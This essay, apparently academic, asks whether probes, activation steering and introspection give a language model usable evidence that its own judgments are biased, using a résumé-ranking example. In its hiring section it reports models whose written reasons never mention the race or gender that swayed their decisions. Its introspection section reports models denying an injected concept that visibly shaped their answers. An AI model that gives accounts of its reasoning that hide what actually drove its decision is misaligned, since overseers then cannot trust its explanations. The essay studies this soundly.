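A company would train its probe on one set of questions and use it on others. Orgad and colleagues tested this kind of transfer on every pairing of their ten datasets. Most of the probes' scores were above .5, but they were seldom higher than the score of the best output-probability method on the same questions, which needs no training on labelled answers.

Even the original scores are generous, because Orgad and colleagues counted an AUC of 0.3 as 0.7 to credit a probe whose signal had reversed on the new dataset. That is reasonable for testing whether the two datasets have anything in common, but a model that trusted such a probe would become more confident in the answers that were more likely to be wrong.

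Some probes did transfer between tasks that require similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions, or WinoBias and other tests of common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific ways of representing truth rather than a universal one. An agent in doubt therefore can't use a probe's score on trivia to judge how much information the probe adds when the agent ranks résumés. Someone would have to measure the probe's likelihood ratio again on rankings, at fixed confidence.

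### Larger models and better measures of confidence

Two studies from 2026 found that a probe had much less to add. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested Gemma 3 27B on hard factual questions with four options. A probe on the activations just before the answer predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUC of .59. Output probability, after calibration on separate questions, scored .62.

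In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) instead placed the probe just after the answer, in the newer Gemma 4 31B. The AUC rose to about .66 and then levelled off in the deeper layers. Combining output probability with two forms of verbal confidence gave nearly the same score.

These results limit the finding of Orgad and colleagues without overturning it, because the experiments differ in several ways. When a model picks one of four numbered options, its output probability compares those options directly. The probability of a written sentence also depends on the model's choice of wording, so it is a poorer measure of confidence and a probe has more room to improve on it. The newer studies also took activations from different positions. Finding out which difference matters would require varying them one at a time.

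A probe may catch mistakes that the model's confidence misses, even when the two have equal scores. Comparing the probe's readings on right and wrong answers given with the same confidence would show whether it does.

Kumaran did something similar for verbal confidence. Eight models answered questions, rated their confidence, and later chose whether to commit to each answer or withdraw it and say "I don't know". For the four models that don't reason at length before answering, he removed the part of verbal confidence that output probability could predict. The remainder still predicted which answers a model would withdraw, with a median AUC of .64, but it predicted whether the answers were right slightly worse than chance, with a median of .49. Output probability with verbal confidence removed in the same way still predicted correctness, with an AUC of .69.

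When one of these models reports its confidence, the part of the report that goes beyond output probability seems to express readiness to stand by the answer, whether or not the answer is true. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models assess an answer right after giving it and store the assessment for later use. The stored assessment explains much about verbal confidence that output probability can't, and the study takes this to suggest a richer evaluation of the answer's quality. The evaluation may well be richer, but Kumaran's results suggest that what it adds to output probability does little to help tell right answers from wrong ones.

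The test is harder to apply to models that reason at length. Kumaran could compute an output probability for seven combinations of reasoning model and dataset, and in four of them verbal confidence predicted correctness better than output probability did. Such a model may have resolved or suppressed any doubts many paragraphs before it writes its final answer. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure output probability for these models, so it is unclear what an engineer should hold fixed when testing a probe on one.

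### What confidence does to a model's behavior

A model's confidence also affects how it reacts when told it may be wrong. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. They then told the model what another language model had answered and how accurate that model was. They had invented this adviser so that they could set its answer and accuracy. Most of the analysis concerns Gemma 3 12B, with confidence measured by calibrated output probability.

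Models changed their answers more readily when they were less confident, as they should. When the researchers hid the model's first answer from it and the adviser disagreed, the chance of a change dropped sharply around a certain confidence level. With an adviser of 50% accuracy, the model changed its answer more often than not if its confidence had been below .77, and mostly kept it above that. For advisers of 60% and 70% accuracy, the thresholds were .92 and .96.

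The first of these figures is odd because, on a question with two options, an adviser who is right half the time is no better than a coin toss. A model that is 70% confident should ignore the advice, yet Gemma usually deferred to it.

Kumaran and colleagues compared the changes in confidence with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Suppose a model is .8 confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. An ideal reasoner would multiply the 4-to-1 odds by 3/7 and end up about .63 confident. After disagreement, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.6 times as far as it should have. In the example, an overreaction of that size would lower the model's confidence to about .37, and it would switch to the other answer. After agreement, Gemma's confidence moved only about a tenth too far.

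When met with disagreement, the model changed its answer 85% of the time if its first answer was hidden and 39% of the time if it was visible. Seeing its first answer also made the model more confident even when it received no advice. An engineer who tells a model about a probe's flag is giving it something like contrary advice, so the model's response may depend on whether its earlier ranking is still visible, which has no bearing on how good the probe is.

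These experiments show that confidence correlates with changes of mind. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested whether confidence has a causal effect on a related decision, whether to answer a question or decline, by steering Gemma 3 27B. The researchers derived a steering direction from 25 correct answers that the model had given with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, then steered the model both ways along it on 500 new questions.

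The model declined 66.5% of the questions under the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push toward high confidence. About two thirds of the effect came from probability shifting between the real options and the option to decline, and about a quarter from a change in how much confidence the model required before answering.

Pushing the model toward high confidence made it answer far more questions without adding to its knowledge, and its accuracy on those it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. A direction in the activations can thus control whether a model stands by its answers while providing little evidence about whether it should.

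### Right answers and sound reasoning

All these probes predict whether an answer is correct, but Agolli points out that bad reasoning can lead to a correct answer and good reasoning to a wrong one. Even a perfect correctness probe would pass a ranking that was swayed by gender if it happened to put the best candidate first. It would also flag a ranking in which the model weighed every résumé fairly but got the order wrong because Dana had invented a degree.

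A correctness probe can still provide some evidence about reasoning, because bad reasoning leads to more errors. Suppose that sound reasoning produced 100 rankings, of which 90 are right, and that gender swayed another 100, of which 60 are right. A probe flags 60% of wrong rankings and 10% of right ones, whatever the reasoning behind them. It flags 15 of the sound rankings and 30 of the swayed ones. A flag is six times as probable if the ranking is wrong, but only twice as probable if gender swayed it. Someone who already knew which rankings were right would learn nothing about the reasoning from the flags.

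The difference affects what else the model should doubt. A flag for a wrong answer is a reason to lower confidence in that answer, whatever made it wrong. If the ranking is wrong because Dana lied, the error may be limited to Dana's place in it, but if gender swayed the model, the other 38 candidates may be in the wrong order too, and so may next week's list.

According to Agolli, no study has yet measured a signal of soundness, by which he means reasoning that responds competently to the information it starts from, even if that information is misleading. Engineers could try to measure one by swapping the candidates' names to label each ranking as swayed or unswayed. They would also need cases where they know the right order, perhaps from résumés they wrote themselves. They could then compare how often the probe flags swayed and unswayed rankings, first among the right rankings and then among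 the wrong ones. A probe that distinguished swayed from unswayed rankings in both groups would be detecting something about the reasoning itself.

### What the probe knows and what the model uses

The knowledge a probe reveals may come partly from its training labels, although the title *LLMs Know More Than They Show* suggests that it belongs to the model. Researchers train a probe on labels that mark which of the model's answers were right, and the model never gets those labels. Suppose the model's activations record that a question is about minor film roles. The probe can learn from the labels that this model is usually wrong about minor film roles. In that case, the model represents the topic, but only the probe contains the information that the model is unreliable on it. The poor transfer between datasets fits this reading quite well, though it also fits the view that models represent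 truth differently for different skills.

Even if a model represents that its answer is wrong, the representation may have no effect. The experiment with 30 answers suggests this, since the model kept producing wrong answers when a probe could pick out a right one from the same set. The Gemma 3 study looked for such an effect on decisions to decline. After the researchers controlled for the model's output probability and verbal confidence, any further information about correctness in its activations predicted those decisions no better than chance (.51).

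In Kumaran's study of Gemma 4, a probe for whether an answer was correct scored about .66, while a probe for whether the model would later withdraw its answer scored about .94, before anyone had mentioned withdrawing. Neither score shows what information the model uses, but Kumaran also found that steering Gemma 4 along a direction specific to verbal confidence changed how often it withdrew its answers.

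A probe's flag gives a model a new reason to doubt its answer only if the model's confidence doesn't already reflect the information the probe detects. Suppose a model has .9 confidence in an answer that the probe flags as likely wrong. If the model already used that information when it set its confidence, it should stay at .9. If it didn't, the flag can justify a drop to, say, .6. The probe's likelihood ratio among answers of equal confidence can distinguish these two cases, but its overall accuracy can't. This ratio is the rate at which the probe flags wrong answers divided by the rate at which it flags right ones.

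## Steering results and features as evidence of bias

A probe that predicts mistakes gives little information about their causes. Steering is better suited to finding those causes. But whether the engineer's result, in which Martin overtook Dana, is evidence of bias depends on what makes an influence on a belief bad.

### Influence and irrelevance

Vavova defines an irrelevant influence on a person's belief as a factor that has influenced the belief but does not bear on whether it is true. The same factor can be irrelevant to one belief and relevant to another. In Vavova's example, Elise's birth in San Francisco may have influenced her opinions about gay rights, but it has no bearing on whether those opinions are true. It does bear on a belief about where Elise was born.

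Steering can support the first part of the definition, as the engineer's edit does for gender, but it can't support the second. Suppose the job is in nursing, and the engineer neutralizes a direction for holding a nursing licence. The ranking would probably change again, but nobody would call the model biased, because a licence bears on who can do the job. The two results look alike inside the network, so the engineer has to judge relevance from what she knows about the job.

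In Christensen's example, a man who finds out that he tends to overrate men's CVs learns more than the engineer does from her result. "Overrate" implies that a candidate's sex affects his ratings, that the effect is a mistake, and that the mistake favors men. The engineer's result shows that gender affected the ranking and helped Dana, but the engineer still needs a reason to call the effect a mistake.

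Some irrelevant influences are no reason to worry, though. If the company chose this model because it was cheap, the price influenced the ranking and has no bearing on Dana's merits, but it is no reason to think the ranking is wrong. If gender is irrelevant, its influence is more worrying, because it moves some candidates up and others down regardless of merit.

### The same résumé under two names

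Karvonen and Marks tested for such an influence with 111 real résumés from people in information technology. They made versions that differed only in signals of race and gender, such as the name and pronouns, and asked models whether the company should interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

With short prompts, the instructions seemed to work, as four open models showed racial gaps of about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its locations, and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11 in favor of Black candidates.

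Commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason first, but returned when the prompt also included an instruction to be highly selective. Every gap favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing all the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

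Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no justification that mentioned race or gender. They also looked closely at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the demographic signal, and found no acknowledgement of that signal either.

In one pair, "Tamika Williams" and "Todd Baker" had the same long career in military IT. The model's explanations for both included the concerns that the résumé could look more polished and that the experience came from government work. The model recommended interviewing Williams despite these concerns, but gave much the same concerns as grounds for rejecting Baker. Someone who read only one explanation would have no reason to object to it.

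The researchers could edit only the open models, because editing requires access to the activations. They took the difference between the groups' average activations on a separate set of short, artificial decision scenarios, divided each entry by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction u for each layer. If b is the midpoint between the groups along u, the edit replaces an activation v with

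v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v extends along u. They did this for race and gender together, at every layer and every token. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5.

### What the edit added

The comparison between names had already shown that the first part of Vavova's definition was met. If a decision flips when only the name and pronouns change, they influenced it, and nobody needs to interpret activations to see this. For the commercial models, this comparison is the only evidence. A recruiter who wants to know whether gender affected Dana's place should therefore start by asking for the ranking again with the names and pronouns swapped.

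The edit adds evidence about why the name matters. Karvonen and Marks found their directions from examples that differed in race and gender, and neutralizing those directions nearly closed the gap. This suggests that the model was responding to the race and gender it inferred from the name, rather than to other things a name can suggest, such as age or social class.

That evidence is most useful where the behavioral comparison is ambiguous. In another test, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni group. Models favored candidates linked to the historically Black colleges Howard and Morehouse over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. The researchers acknowledge that the colleges may also differ in prestige or academic focus. But the edit, which they had built from names, greatly reduced this gap too. This is good evidence, though not proof, that the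 models were inferring race from the college, because a direction that separates two groups may also carry other things the model associates with them.

Editing the activations can also help when the text can't be changed cleanly. Suppose Dana's résumé mentions a women's college, a netball team and maternity leave. Changing only "Dana" to "Daniel" would leave a combination of details that is very unlikely for a man, and rewriting those details might change the qualifications. The engineer can instead leave the text alone and edit the activations. Karvonen and Marks neutralized race and gender together, so we can't tell from their edit which of the two affected a particular decision, but the engineer neutralized only gender.

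### Whether gender bears on merit

The second part of the definition is harder to settle than it looks. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (May 2026), Wang, Shen and Thaler tested 29 models across 177 occupations. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates whose résumés stated their gender, race and disability status. Twenty of the models had gone through instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and human preferences. With qualifications held equal, these models selected women 13% more often than men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. The advantage for women was about as large as the effect of an extra year of education.

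These attributes influenced the choices, but Wang and colleagues leave open whether the models' inferences from them are accurate, and say the pattern could be rational inference or harmful bias. An employer might think, for instance, that a woman had to overcome more obstacles than a man to earn the same credentials, and infer that she has greater ability. The models did give candidates from all three disadvantaged groups more credit for the same general skills. Whether such an inference is correct depends on how well people perform once hired, which a model's activations can't reveal.

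The law or the company may also forbid the use of gender, even if it has some predictive value. A ranking that uses it then breaks a rule, which gives the recruiter good reason to reject it but doesn't show that it is wrong about who would do the job best. But if nobody has evidence that gender predicts performance beyond what the résumés show, it is reasonable to treat gender as irrelevant both to who would do the job best and to how the candidates may be ranked.

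Researchers often stipulate which attributes are relevant. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, an August study of occupational bias, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) count an attribute as irrelevant if it shouldn't change a rational assessor's estimate of someone's expertise once profession and education are fixed. They treat gender, race and socioeconomic status as irrelevant, but education and the difference between a child and an adult as relevant. They then use the same measure of how strongly a model represents someone as an expert to compare different groups. Because of their judgments about relevance, they take higher scores for adults than for children as a sign that the measure works, but call higher scores for White users than for Hispanic users latent bias.

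Whether a trait is relevant can depend on the job. Speaking Mandarin is irrelevant when choosing between two programmers who have no Mandarin-speaking clients, but it is a qualification for a job serving such clients. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) took 100 artificial résumés without names and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of different groups in Singapore. They excluded jobs that required a particular language.

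### Which way to correct

An agent that accepts both parts of the definition still doesn't know which way to correct its answer. Wang and colleagues compared their results with experiments in which researchers sent applications to human employers. The table shows how often employers responded favorably, or models selected a candidate, relative to the comparison group. The table's model figures combine separate estimates for each model, so the race figure is 9% rather than 8%.

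| Comparison | Human employers | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Women against men | 4% more | 13% more |
| Black against White candidates | 32% fewer | 9% more |
| Disabled against non-disabled candidates | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |

A model that learned only that it was "biased" about race might assume it shared human employers' bias against Black candidates. Suppose two candidates are equally good, and the model's bias has raised the odds of choosing the Black candidate from 1 to 1.09. Dividing the odds by 1.09 corrects this and returns the chance of choosing that candidate from 52% to 50%. If the model instead tried to undo a penalty as large as the human one, it would divide the odds by 0.68 and raise the chance to about 62%.

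Wang and colleagues found no significant interactions between the effects, so the log odds can be added for people who belong to more than one group. For a disabled woman compared with a non-disabled man, the sum is 0.119 − 0.066 = 0.053, an advantage of about 5% in the odds, so a correction for gender alone would be too large for her.

Tan and colleagues found a gender bias in the opposite direction. Across the 18 models they tested, résumés with markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men had the advantage. The country, cues and comparisons all differed from those in the other studies, so the findings don't contradict each other, but the result is another reason not to infer the direction of a bias from general knowledge. Asking the models for a short explanation didn't reliably make their decisions fairer, and for some models and settings it made the disparities worse.

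Even a measurement from the right model can suggest the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues measured, at each layer of Olmo-3-32B, how far stating a candidate's group moved the activations toward choosing that candidate, and how instruction tuning changed this effect. At the final layer, the change was positive for gender (0.267) and race (0.440) but negative for disability (−0.083), in line with the overall pattern in the models' choices. Averaged across all layers, however, the change for disability was positive (0.049). An engineer who reported only that average would correctly rank disability lowest but wrongly suggest that the training had helped disabled candidates.

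In the hiring case, the engineer's edit indicates the direction of gender's influence, because Dana fell when gender stopped counting. But it doesn't show that the influence was large. An advantage of 13% turns an even chance into one of about 53%, which will usually decide only close cases.

### How an edit can mislead

A steering test depends on the edited network still working more or less normally. Karvonen and Marks first tried setting the activations along the demographic directions to zero. This worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, which they suspect is due to Gemma-3's unusually large activations. In the earlier two-number example, men averaged 4 along the gender direction and women −2, so zero lay between them. If the averages were 104 and 98, the midpoint of 101 would still be an ordinary value, but zero would be far outside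 the range the later layers had received before, and a change in the ranking after such an edit would not be evidence about gender.

Moving activations to the midpoint is gentler, but it also has side effects. In the realistic setting, it raised the share of candidates that Gemma-3 12B accepted from 53.5% to 67.0% and lowered Mistral's from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks say these changes mainly reflect the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain Gemma-3 12B's increase. The largest gap between groups they report for any combination of model, prompt and instruction is 15 points. Even with a gap that large, the favored group's acceptance rate before the edit would have been only about 61%, below the 67.0% overall rate after it, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient in general.

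This leniency doesn't account for the main result. If the edit had made the model equally more lenient toward everyone, a 10-point gap would have shrunk only to about 9 points, but the actual gaps ended below 2.5. Side effects are a bigger problem for a single ranking, which has no average gap to examine. For example, Martin might overtake Dana because the edit made the model more lenient about short careers.

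The strength of the steering also matters. Fuentes and Mueller found an "expertise" direction by comparing activations for sentences in which people describe themselves as experts or as novices. They usually steered by adding or subtracting five times the average difference between the two sets of activations. They tested Llama-3-8B on 111 résumés, each in four versions. Without steering, the model accepted 95.3% of them. Steering toward expertise raised this to 98.9%, and steering away from it lowered it to 41.2%.

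Yet without steering, the candidates that Llama-3-8B rejected often had higher expertise scores than the ones it accepted. With only 21 rejections and a small difference, there is too little evidence to conclude that the model penalizes expertise. But there is no sign that its ordinary decisions follow this direction, even though strong steering along it can change them.

An engineer can allow for this by comparing the size of the steering change with the differences that occur naturally. Suppose that moving the activations 10 units along a direction changes the log odds of an interview by 2, which would raise an even chance to 88%. If men and women normally differ by only 0.1 units along that direction, and the effect is proportional, the natural difference changes the log odds by 0.02. That raises an even chance to 50.5%, so the direction has almost no effect on the model's ordinary decisions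 despite its large effect under steering.

Edits can also miss an influence that works through more than one direction. Suppose Dana leads Martin by 4 points, and two separate gender directions have each given her 3. Neutralizing either one still leaves her a point ahead, so neither test alone reveals the influence, but neutralizing both puts Martin 2 points ahead. Each direction still counts as an influence under Vavova's definition, which doesn't require that the person would have believed otherwise without the factor. Karvonen and Marks reduced this risk by editing every layer, which catches a direction that reappears later in the network, but information in a different form could still affect the result.

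Finally, Dana and Martin may be so close that almost any edit would swap them. The engineer can check this by making random edits of the same size as the gender edit. Suppose the gender edit reverses the order in 90% of the cases where gender decided it. Suppose also that random edits reverse the order of candidates this close 45% of the time, and the engineer takes that as the rate for cases where gender didn't decide it. A reversal then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises a prior suspicion of 10% to only 18%. If random edits reverse the order just 3% of the time, the ratio is 30 and the suspicion rises to 77%.

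Random edits may be too easy a comparison, though, because activations have thousands of dimensions and a random direction will be almost perpendicular to any direction the model uses. A stricter test compares the gender direction with others that matter to the decision. In Llama-3-8B, Fuentes and Mueller lowered the acceptance rate from 95.3% to 85.4% by steering away from "collaboration", and to 88.5% by steering away from "adaptability". Since many directions can change hiring decisions, showing that a gender direction changes them isn't enough to show bias. Karvonen and Marks have better evidence because their edit specifically closed the gap between candidates with the same qualifications.

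### From an active feature to an active bias

Checking whether a feature is active is easier than steering because it doesn't require changing the model. But if a feature that researchers associate with gender bias is active during a ranking, that doesn't by itself show that gender bias is operating. Inferring bias this way resembles what neuroscientists call reverse inference, which is inferring a particular mental process from activity in a part of the brain. The amygdala, for example, is often active when people are afraid, but it also responds to things that are new or rewarding, so its activity alone doesn't show that someone was afraid.

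As with a probe's false flags, the strength of the evidence depends heavily on how often the feature is active without the bias. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 decisions are biased, and that a feature is active in 60% of the biased decisions and 20% of the unbiased ones. It is then active in 60 biased decisions and 180 unbiased ones, so the probability of bias when the feature is active is 60/240, or 25%. That is well above the original 10%, but the decision is still probably unbiased.

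A feature that was active in every biased decision and in 20% of unbiased ones would raise the probability of bias only to 36%. If it were active in 60% of biased decisions but only 2% of unbiased ones, the probability would be 77%. Researchers who studied only biased decisions would wrongly prefer the first feature because it was active in all of them.

A feature for women's first names wouldn't help, since it would be active on Dana's résumé whether or not her gender affected her place. It would be more useful to know how much the feature contributes to the decision. Karvonen and Marks explored this with attribution patching, which estimates how much each feature affects the model's preference for "yes" over "no". Models in which more of the influential features concerned race or gender seemed to show larger gaps later, under realistic prompts. But the researchers had few models and many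 possible ways to analyze them, and they couldn't consistently predict which instructions against bias would fail, so they rightly draw no strong conclusion.

A feature or direction can also be less specific than its name suggests. Fuentes and Mueller found directions for ten job-related attributes, and most of them pointed in similar directions. In Gemma-2-2B, the candidates that the model accepted scored slightly higher on expertise, leadership, creativity, collaboration and "diversity". A high expertise score is therefore also some evidence that the model represents the candidate as a good leader. Someone who had measured only one of these attributes might have attributed the decision to it.

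### A bias that may not affect the answer

A model can also represent a biased association without any visible effect on its answer. Fuentes and Mueller looked for this in three small open models, using 100 work-related questions for each of 20 occupations. They added a line about the user, saying, for example, that she was a woman, or a woman and a developer. They measured how far the activations pointed along the expertise direction and how hard the answer was to read, on the assumption that a model will write more complex text for an expert. Steering toward expertise did make the answers more complex.

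The expertise scores differed between groups even though the reading level of the answers barely changed with race or gender. Users who said they had a high income, however, generally got more complex answers. Gemma-2-2B represented White and Black users as more expert than Hispanic and Asian ones, while Gemma-2-9B gave high expertise scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. Stating the user's occupation reduced the differences in expertise scores for two of the models but often increased them for Gemma-2-9B.

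Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of behavior underestimate the bias in these models. Their evidence from the questions partly supports this, but reading level is a crude measure. Two answers can be equally hard to read even if one is more condescending or leaves out something important, so the scores may have affected the answers in ways the researchers didn't measure. The evidence from hiring is weaker, because although the main text describes internal differences between groups there too, the appendix reports no significant differences by race or gender in hiring rates or expertise scores.

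Suppose a model learns that it represented a user as less expert because she is a woman. If this didn't affect its answer, gender wasn't an irrelevant influence under Vavova's definition, the first part of which requires an effect. The model then has no reason to change that answer, though it has good reason to check for an effect by asking the same question on behalf of a man. It should also be careful about relying on the result in other contexts. Mistral's racial gap was only 2 points until Karvonen and Marks added a company's name, its locations and some text from its careers page.

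## When the doubting agent must interpret the evidence itself

A model must take in and interpret an adverse reading before it can respond to it, and it does both with the same network that ranked the candidates. People who get evidence that their own thinking is impaired have a similar problem.

In Christensen's version of the hypoxia case, a pilot flying above 13,000 feet over Alaska starts to doubt her fuel calculation. Suppose she learned her altitude from the altimeter. She must use the same brain that may be short of oxygen both to read the altimeter and to work out what the reading means.

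### From the dial to the belief

Hypoxia could cause her to make a mistake at any of three steps. She has to read the instrument, and might misread 13,000 feet as 3,000. She has to judge what the reading implies, and might decide that she can't be hypoxic because her head feels clear. Then she has to revise her belief about the fuel, and might fly on even after concluding that her calculation is unreliable.

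The steps aren't equally hard. Christensen notes that hypoxia may impair complicated thinking and leave simpler thinking mostly intact. Working out whether the fuel will last takes several stages of arithmetic, while reading a dial takes a glance, so a pilot may read the altimeter correctly even when nobody should trust their fuel calculation.

Now suppose the engineer adds a short report to the model's input, stating that a probe has flagged the ranking. In tests, the probe flagged 80% of the rankings that gender had swayed and 5% of the others, and gender sways about one ranking in ten. The model has to read the report, picking out these figures and keeping track of what each one refers to. It then has to judge what they imply by combining them into a 64% probability that gender swayed this ranking. Finally, it has to revise its confidence in Dana by an amount that fits that probability.

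An engineer can test each step separately by asking the model to repeat the figures, then to estimate the probability that gender influenced the ranking, and then to give its confidence in Dana again. A model may pass the first test and fail the others. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B overreacted to contrary advice. The model's input included the adviser's accuracy, so the model probably went wrong in judging or revising rather than in reading.

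### The regress argument

A skeptic could object that it makes no difference how well the model does on such tests:

1. The engineer's report gives the model an independent reason for self-doubt only if the model can use the report without relying on the suspect process.
2. The model can't use the report without interpreting it.
3. The model interprets the report with the suspect process.
4. So the report doesn't give the model an independent reason for self-doubt.

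It wouldn't help for the engineer to add a second report certifying that the model interprets reports of this kind correctly, because the model would have to interpret that report too. The same is true of a third report about the second, and of any report after that.

Unlike the argument from shared activations, this one applies to evidence from any source, including a warning from ground control. That is a reason to be suspicious of it. If it were sound, a drunk man could never learn from a breathalyzer that he shouldn't drive, because he would have to read the display while drunk.

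Premise 3 is the weak point. Only the way the model weighs candidates is in doubt here, and understanding the sentence "the probe flagged this ranking" is a different task. The same network does both, just as the pilot uses one brain to read the altimeter and to calculate her fuel, but that alone doesn't make the model's understanding of the sentence suspect.

### When only part of the reasoning is impaired

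Christensen's Two Diseases case showed that a drug can ruin one kind of reasoning without affecting another. In another of his cases, the agent has to choose which kind to use. Gabi learns that someone has slipped them a drug that affects only modus ponens, the inference from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B". The drug causes as many mistakes as Alicia's did, and people notice them just as rarely. Gabi then has to solve Alicia's birthday puzzle, which they could also solve using other rules of logic.

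If Gabi can avoid modus ponens, they can be highly confident of their answer. But if they have good evidence that they are so used to modus ponens that they would slip back into it without noticing, they should be less confident, even though a sound method is available. How confident they should be depends on how likely they are to stick to that method.

A model could make a similar mistake. It might read the figures correctly and then reason that Dana is obviously the strongest candidate, so this must be one of the false alarms. It would appear to be assessing the probe, but it would be relying again on the suspect process.

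An engineer can look for this by keeping the figures fixed and changing who would lose. Suppose she gives the model the same report about two rankings, where correcting the first would move a woman down and correcting the second would move a man down. If the model answers 64% both times, there is no sign that the bias has affected its judgment of the evidence. If it answers 40% when the woman would lose and 64% when the man would, the bias has probably affected its assessment of the probe as well as its ranking, which puts it in the same position as Isaac, who loathes his president.

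A model that passes this test with a short, numerical report may still do badly with a longer one. Interpreting a full account of a steering experiment, with its side effects and controls, requires much more judgment, so a bias has more opportunities to interfere.

### Trusting oneself by default

The skeptic can ask what basis the model has for relying on its reading of numbers. If the model needs evidence that this reading is reliable, it will have to interpret that evidence too, and the regress starts again.

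Christensen finds it plausible that agents have a default entitlement to trust their own thinking, which they can lose if they get evidence against it. The view is attractive mainly because it seems nobody could rationally base a belief on a source without being entitled to trust some source. He adds that people usually have reason to trust a belief under a general description, such as "a belief about which of two letters comes first in the alphabet". The pilot can likewise trust her reading of the altimeter as a belief about a number on a dial, without assuming that the number is 13,000.

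Christensen has ordinary adults in mind, but his reason doesn't depend on anything specific to people. So it seems fair to give a model the same default trust in its reading of a short, clear report, unless it has evidence that it misreads such reports.

The model can't also use this default to defend its ranking, because the report is specific evidence against the way it ranked the candidates. The model has no comparable evidence against its ability to read a percentage.

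### When the doubt covers everything

This reply to the skeptic fails if the doubt extends to all of the model's reasoning. Christensen considers an extreme version of Hui's drug that wrecks people's thinking about everything. Hui's colleagues could watch the volunteers form bizarre beliefs and conclude that the drug works. But it isn't clear that Hui herself could respond rationally to the news that she has just taken it.

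Suppose the engineer reports that damage to the model's weights has left its judgments on every subject, including reports, no better than chance. If the model believes this, it should distrust its own reading of the report, which is its only reason for believing it. If it then sets the report aside, it has no reason to distrust its reading, so it has reason to believe the report again. Christensen discusses a related paradox in which agents learn that they will believe something only if it is false. He says that no position seems rationally stable in that case, and he doesn't expect his Independence principle to solve such cases.

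The skeptic is therefore right about total impairment. The report may be true, and the model may become less confident after reading it, but the model can't identify any reasoning of its own that would make that response rational. Most real evidence will indicate something between a fault in how a model weighs candidates and a fault in everything it does. The more of its reasoning the evidence calls into question, the less the model can rely on its own reading of that evidence.

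### Why the recruiter is better placed

The recruiter can read the same report without using the model's reasoning. She can accept a finding that all the model's judgments are worthless, throw away the list, and read the résumés herself. Such a finding gives her a good independent reason to doubt the ranking, but it gives the model no reason that it can use.

Christensen compares the assessment that his Independence principle requires to the view a third party would form. The recruiter is an actual third party, but the model has to work out what a third party would think, so in Christensen's phrase it acts "both as judger and as judged".

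Her advantage is smaller when the model's impairment is only partial, and she can lose it. If she also favors women, she may dismiss the flag for the same bad reason as the model. If she formed her opinion of Dana from the model's list, she may defend the list with arguments she took from it. The engineer also couldn't get a third party by giving the report to a second copy of the model, because a copy with the same weights would tend to misread the same reports.

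### Whether the model could look for itself

If interpreting a report is risky, perhaps the model could notice the bias directly through introspection, without an engineer. It would then have no report to read, but it would still have to introspect reliably, judge what it had noticed, and revise its belief.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a model's description of its own internal state to count as introspection. The description must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that it depends causally on the state and would have differed if the state had. The influence must be internal, so a model that works out its state by reading its own earlier answers doesn't qualify. Finally, the model must represent being in the state before describing it. A model that completes "I am thinking about" with "love" because it has an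 impulse to say that word fails this last condition.

Lindsey tested models against these conditions using a form of steering called concept injection. He recorded a model's activations when someone asked it about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words to get a direction that represents the concept. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its activations and asked whether it detected one, adding the direction while the model processed the question and answered. To succeed, the model had to say yes before mentioning the concept, identify the concept correctly, and write coherently.

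Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the injection was at the best layer (about two thirds of the way through the network) and at a suitable strength. The released Claude models tested gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injections didn't increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply making the model agreeable. In some failures, the model denied noticing anything while the concept visibly affected its answer. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it denied detecting a thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

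Suppose a model could notice gender bias at these rates, and gender swayed one ranking in ten. If the model reported no bias, the probability of bias would fall only from 10% to about 8%. A report of bias would be much more informative. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 3%, roughly the highest that fits with none in 100, such a report would raise the probability of bias to about 43%.

Those rates also depend on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 answers suggested that the model was aware of that concept. A model that nobody has warned about gender bias would presumably find the bias even harder to notice.

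In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's response and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. But if he had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, it accepted the word as intentional. So the model seems to check its earlier internal state when deciding whether an answer was its own, and corrupting that state can lead it to accept an answer it would otherwise have called an accident.

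### What the model detects

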